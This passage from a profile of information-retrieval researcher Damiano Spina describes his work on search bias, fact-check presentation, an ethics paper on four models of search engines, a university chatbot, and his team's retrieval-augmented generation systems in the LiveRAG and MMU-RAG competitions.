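Spina has also worked with companies. With SEEK, which runs an Australian job-search site, he studied how job seekers change their queries and what they learn as they search. ARDC's *Linkage Projects* describes a publicly funded project that used job search as its example of a complex task, and the same grant supported some of the research on spoken search. With Microsoft, he studied the tasks people do at work and how digital assistants might recognise and help with them. Spina, Cavedon and Pathiyan Cherumanal are also three of the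 five inventors on a US patent owned by Inference Communications, a Melbourne company. *System and Method for Automating the Training of Enterprise Customer Response Systems* (Kulkarni, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train the automated agents that answer customers' calls. When an agent fails to understand a caller, the system compares the caller's words with phrases it already knows. If the match is close enough, it labels the new phrase automatically, and if not, it asks a person. Spina's active learning research in Madrid had similarly used uncertainty to decide which tweets an analyst should label.

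## What has he done and said about AI search and fact-checking at ADM+S?

Spina leads an ADM+S project called Quantifying and Measuring Bias and Engagement. Standard tests of search engines check whether the results are relevant, but ten relevant results can all take the same side. Spina and his colleagues want tests that also measure bias and fairness.

ADM+S's *Quantifying and Measuring Bias and Engagement* sets out the project's questions: whether researchers can measure bias by watching people use a search engine or an assistant; how people perceive fairness, bias and trust; and whether signals from wearable sensors and records of clicks and swipes agree with the ratings people give when asked. Misinformation is the main test case, and the partners include the ABC, RMIT ABC Fact Check, Google Australia and the German organisation AlgorithmWatch. The team includes three of the centre's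 chief investigators, and Spina is an associate investigator.

*Quantifying and measuring bias and engagement in automated decision-making* (Spina, Hettiachchi and McCosker, 2024) describes three phases of research: participatory work, online studies with crowdworkers, and controlled laboratory studies. The last phase presumably includes Kaixin Ji's research with wearable sensors.

Companies such as Google don't publish exactly how their search engines rank pages, so outsiders have to judge the engines by their results. According to the online index of computing papers, Binh Le, Spina, Falk Scholer and Hui Xian Chia published a crowdsourcing method for measuring bias in these engines in 2022, with searches about COVID as the case study.

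### Do readers understand a fact-check?

In *Designing and Evaluating Presentation Strategies for Fact-Checked Content*, Hettiachchi, McCosker and colleagues (2023) tested whether a better layout helps readers come away from a fact-check with the right verdict. Danula Hettiachchi, then at RMIT, was the first author and Spina the last.

They began with a four-hour workshop for ten fact-checkers, communication experts and researchers. The participants marked up real fact-checks, ranked their parts by importance and built new layouts from Lego, using taller blocks for parts that needed more attention. They wanted a clear verdict, a short summary and visible signs of who had done the checking. They also designed versions for voice assistants but worried about the effort of asking for each detail in turn, which one participant compared to "a game of 20 questions".

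The experiment that followed tested only versions for the screen. It used eight fact-checks of politicians' statements, four from the American site PolitiFact and four from RMIT ABC Fact Check, balanced between true and false verdicts and between the main parties. The researchers prepared each one in four versions:

| Version | What it added to the plain text |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Improved presentation | A graphic showing the verdict, sub-headings and a short summary |
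| Improved credibility | The organisation's accreditation, the author's photo and background, and a list of sources |
| Both | All six additions |

Each participant read all eight fact-checks, two in each version, and then said whether the fact-check had found the claim true or false. They also answered a question about the content, explained the reasoning in their own words and rated the report. The researchers recruited crowdworkers in the United States and paid them US$5 each. They excluded 10 people who had not opened every report and 13 who got too many content questions wrong. The remaining 76 took 51 minutes on average.

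Readers got the verdict right 82.9% of the time without the presentation changes and 89.1% of the time with them. They made 52 mistakes in 304 readings without the changes and 33 in 304 with them. The credibility changes produced the same two percentages, and both differences were statistically significant. Together, the figures imply that readers were about 12 percentage points more accurate with all six additions than with none.

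It's less clear which additions helped. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether graphic ratings make fact-checks more effective, and this experiment couldn't isolate the graphic's effect because the graphic always came with a summary and sub-headings. The credibility additions did not make the reports seem more credible. Readers rated them 4.89 out of 6 with the additions and 4.96 without, which is not a significant difference. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that their simple rating questions partly explain this result.

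Older participants and those with more trust in science read the verdicts more accurately. People also tended to do better when the claim came from a politician on the opposing political side. Democrats, for example, more often misread fact-checks of Democratic or Australian Labor politicians.

All the verdicts were either true or false, whereas real ones are often "half true" or "mostly false", which are probably harder to convey. The main measure was whether people understood the verdict, but someone can understand that a fact-checker called a claim false and still believe the claim.

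### Four models of a search engine

*Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) examines whether search engines should put fact-checkers' verdicts at the top of their results or bury them on later pages. Spina and Scholer are the co-authors from RMIT. Simon Coghlan, who works on digital ethics, and Chia, a doctoral student in law, are at the University of Melbourne.

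They borrow their method from medical ethics, where a well-known paper described several kinds of doctor, from one who only gives the facts to one who steers the patient. Their four kinds of search engine are Customer Servant, Librarian, Journalist and Teacher, in order of how much the engine intervenes. One example they use to show how the four differ is the query "COVID-19 vaccination alters DNA in humans".

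Customer Servant returns every page that contains the words in the query, in no particular order, so rumours and rebuttals are mixed together. The user can see exactly why each page was returned, which is why medical and legal researchers still use this kind of search. But people often don't know the right words, so a page explaining that the vaccine "does not change your genes" might never appear.

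A Librarian search engine infers what the user wants from signals such as location, past searches and what other people clicked. Coghlan and colleagues think this usually respects people's wishes better than taking their words literally, and they say most web search today works this way. But the engine doesn't assess whether content is true, so it may put a false story at the top if the story is popular or the user often reads conspiracy theories.

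Journalist also responds to what the user wants, but it moves accurate pages up and some misleading ones down. For the vaccine query, a rebuttal from a health agency would probably come first, and some of the rumours would still appear further down. The main argument for this is that misinformed people can infect others. The paper cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows limits on a person's liberty only to prevent harm to other people.

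They raise several objections to Journalist. Some people search for a rumour out of curiosity or to debunk it, and the engine would hinder them for no benefit. A critic could also ask for proof that search results cause the harm in question. The paper's reply is that such effects are hard to measure and that demanding proof may be asking too much when the risk to society is serious. The hardest objection is probably the slippery slope. False claims about history and politics also do harm, so an engine that intervenes in a pandemic could come to intervene almost everywhere. Some people would welcome that, according to the paper, because they think democracy depends on accurate information.

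The Teacher search engine goes furthest. It might fill the first few pages with expert information about vaccines, histories of vaccine panics and studies of why people believe conspiracy theories, and it might remove the rumours altogether. Users who wanted to learn about the subject could learn a great deal. But most people searching in a pandemic only want to know what is safe, and Spina and his co-authors call Teacher a disproportionate way to protect them. A Teacher can also be wrong, and its users would have few other pages to check it against.

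Coghlan and colleagues conclude that no single model is right for every situation, and they say they are not arguing for any one of them. But their arguments narrow the choice to Librarian and Journalist, because they prefer Librarian to Customer Servant in most cases and find Teacher excessive even in a pandemic.

They also predict that language models will push search towards Teacher. A chatbot writes one answer and leaves out most of what it could have included, and its developers add guardrails, or limits on what it will say. The paper describes guardrails as an attempt to align a model's output with human values, but also as direct intervention and often censorship. Guardrails can fail, and even when they work, someone has to decide what counts as inappropriate. The paper also cites research by Weronika Łajewska, which found that people have trouble spotting factual errors in such answers,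 even when the system provides explanations. Spina co-wrote two papers with Łajewska on these problems in 2024.

The authors note that the European Union has placed legal duties on large search engines, but they think it unclear how well the laws will work. They are wary of leaving so much influence to for-profit companies. They are not convinced by state-run search engines either, because a government could use one for political ends. In *What makes a good search engine?*, an article for general readers, Coghlan, Spina and colleagues (2025) urge people to demand transparency and accountability from technology companies.

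### Other articles and teaching

Spina was the first author of "Human-AI Cooperation to Tackle Misinformation and Polarization", a 2023 article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. His six co-authors included Mark Sanderson, Gianluca Demartini and Ryen White. The title fits his earlier research with Demartini on dividing fact-checking between people and software.

In 2025 Spina and eleven other search researchers, including Demartini and Hauff, wrote *Preaching to the ChoIR*, about what their field could teach AI researchers. They compare the arrival of ChatGPT with the rise of web search in the late 1990s, which profoundly changed information retrieval. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, partly because information retrieval is a much smaller field.

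Spina has also turned his research into a course on responsible AI for doctoral students, which he ran at the University of Udine. The 61-page report on the course, published in 2024, has 24 authors. A half-day version followed at a 2025 conference in Melbourne. In a public post, Spina said it drew on his DECRA fellowship and the ADM+S project.

### Walert

Spina also leads the development of Walert, a chatbot that answers common questions about studying computing at RMIT. The team demonstrated it on an Amazon Echo smart speaker at the university's open day in August 2023, and to visiting high-school students a month later. They also meant the demonstration to teach prospective students about the risks and limits of such systems (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Tian and colleagues, 2024, *Walert*).

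That version could cover only the questions and answers that the team had compiled by hand. RMIT University now describes Walert as a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The demonstration attracted interest elsewhere in the university, and RMIT's IT department began building a chatbot for the whole institution.

### G-RAG

In 2025 Spina and four colleagues entered the LiveRAG Challenge, a competition held with the SIGIR conference. Each team had two hours to answer 500 new questions by searching a collection of 15 million web documents. Every team had to write its answers with the same language model, Falcon3-10B, so they competed mainly on search and on the instructions they gave the model.

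Ran, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge*, describe their system, G-RAG. One of the questions that the organisers published was whether going barefoot outdoors is linked to reduced inflammation. G-RAG would handle it like this:

1. The language model drafts a short answer that could be true, before it has seen any documents. It might write that walking barefoot lowers inflammation by reducing stress. The draft may be wrong, but it contains words that a useful page is also likely to contain.
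2. The system searches twice, once with the question and once with the draft. Each search uses both an index of words and an index that matches passages by meaning. A passage earns 1/(60 + its rank) from each index. One that comes first in one index and fourth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/64, or about 0.032, twice as much as a passage that comes second in only one.
3. The model reads each passage and judges whether it helps to answer the question. The system ranks the passages by the probability of a "Yes" and drops any below 0.5.
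4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining passages and the original question, without the draft.

Before the contest, the team compared 96 versions of the system on 100 practice questions. How the system expanded the question affected the results most, but the best version did not expand it at all. Rewriting a question could make the results worse, as when the model wrongly corrected the name of a start-up called Ryse to "rise". The team then tried adding the draft answer. The versions with and without it both averaged 1.75 on relevance, and the new one did better on eight questions, worse on seven and the same on the other 85. The team entered the new version, but this test gives no real evidence that drafting an answer helped.

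Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, the organisers' report, give these results:

| Score | What it measures | Range | G-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (judged by a language model) | Whether the answer contains the reference answer's main claims and stays on the question | −1 to 2 | 1.20 |
| Faithfulness (judged by a language model) | Whether the retrieved passages support the answer's claims | −1 to 1 | 0.48 |
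| Coverage (judged by people) | How many of the reference answer's vital claims appear | 0 to 2 | 1.62 |
| Relatedness (judged by people) | How much of the answer's important content relates to the question | 0 to 2 | 1.88 |
| Quality (judged by people) | Fluency, suitable length and similar qualities | 0 to 2 | 1.67 |

Falcon3 scored only 0.34 for correctness without search. G-RAG had the highest correctness in its session, but two teams in the other session scored slightly higher. The organisers then had people judge the 13 leading teams on 105 questions that both sessions shared. G-RAG came first on all three human scores and won the US$5,000 prize.

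The 70 teams from 27 countries that ADM+S (2025) reported for the competition were applicants. The organisers chose 40 of them, and 25 submitted their answers on time. The win was still a strong one, especially as, according to ADM+S (2025), the team did most of the development in about six weeks. Kun Ran, Shuoqi Sun and Khoi Nguyen Dinh Anh wrote the software, while Spina and Oleg Zendel supervised and helped to design the study.

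An answer can score highly without being true. Software generated the questions and reference answers from web pages, and the reference answer about going barefoot says that it reduces signs of inflammation within minutes. The scientific evidence for this is thin, but a system would gain marks for repeating it. Drafting an answer first could worsen the problem, since a draft that says "yes" may lead the system to retrieve pages that agree. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether this step amplifies bias.

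### R2RAG and the work of 2026

Ran, Alaofi and colleagues (2026) describe the team's next system, R2RAG, in *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition*. It does not use a draft answer. A language model first decides whether a question needs more than one web search. For a simple question, the system searches with three rewordings, ranks the results and writes an answer. For a complex one, it searches in rounds, and after each round the model checks what is still missing and writes a new query. The search stops when the model judges the evidence sufficient, or when the system has collected more than 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or completed five rounds.

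The instructions also encourage balanced answers on controversial topics, which is closer to Journalist than to Teacher. The language model is small enough for the whole system to run on a single consumer graphics card.

Twenty people from RMIT tried two designs during development. The one that searched in rounds handled complex questions better than the single-search design but gave long-winded answers to simple ones, so R2RAG uses both.

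R2RAG won the Best Dynamic Evaluation award in the Open Source category of the Text-to-Text track at the NeurIPS 2025 MMU-RAG competition. In the dynamic evaluation, users asked their own questions and compared answers from several systems side by side. ADM+S (2025) reported that 81 teams registered but only eight submitted a working system, so R2RAG had at most seven competitors. *NightFeats @ MMU-RAGent NeurIPS 2025* (Fever and Aslam, 2026) also reports a Best Dynamic Evaluation award in the same track, presumably in the closed-source category.

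Spina also studied eye movements and personality in search with Jiaman He and four others, in a paper listed in CHIIR 2026's *Accepted Papers*.

Zendel, Ran and three others continued the competition work without him that year at TREC, an American evaluation campaign. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran et al., 2026), they again found no clear benefit from searching with a made-up answer. They also found that human judges preferred the cheaper of two systems on 13 of 17 topics, even though its reports covered fewer of the required points.
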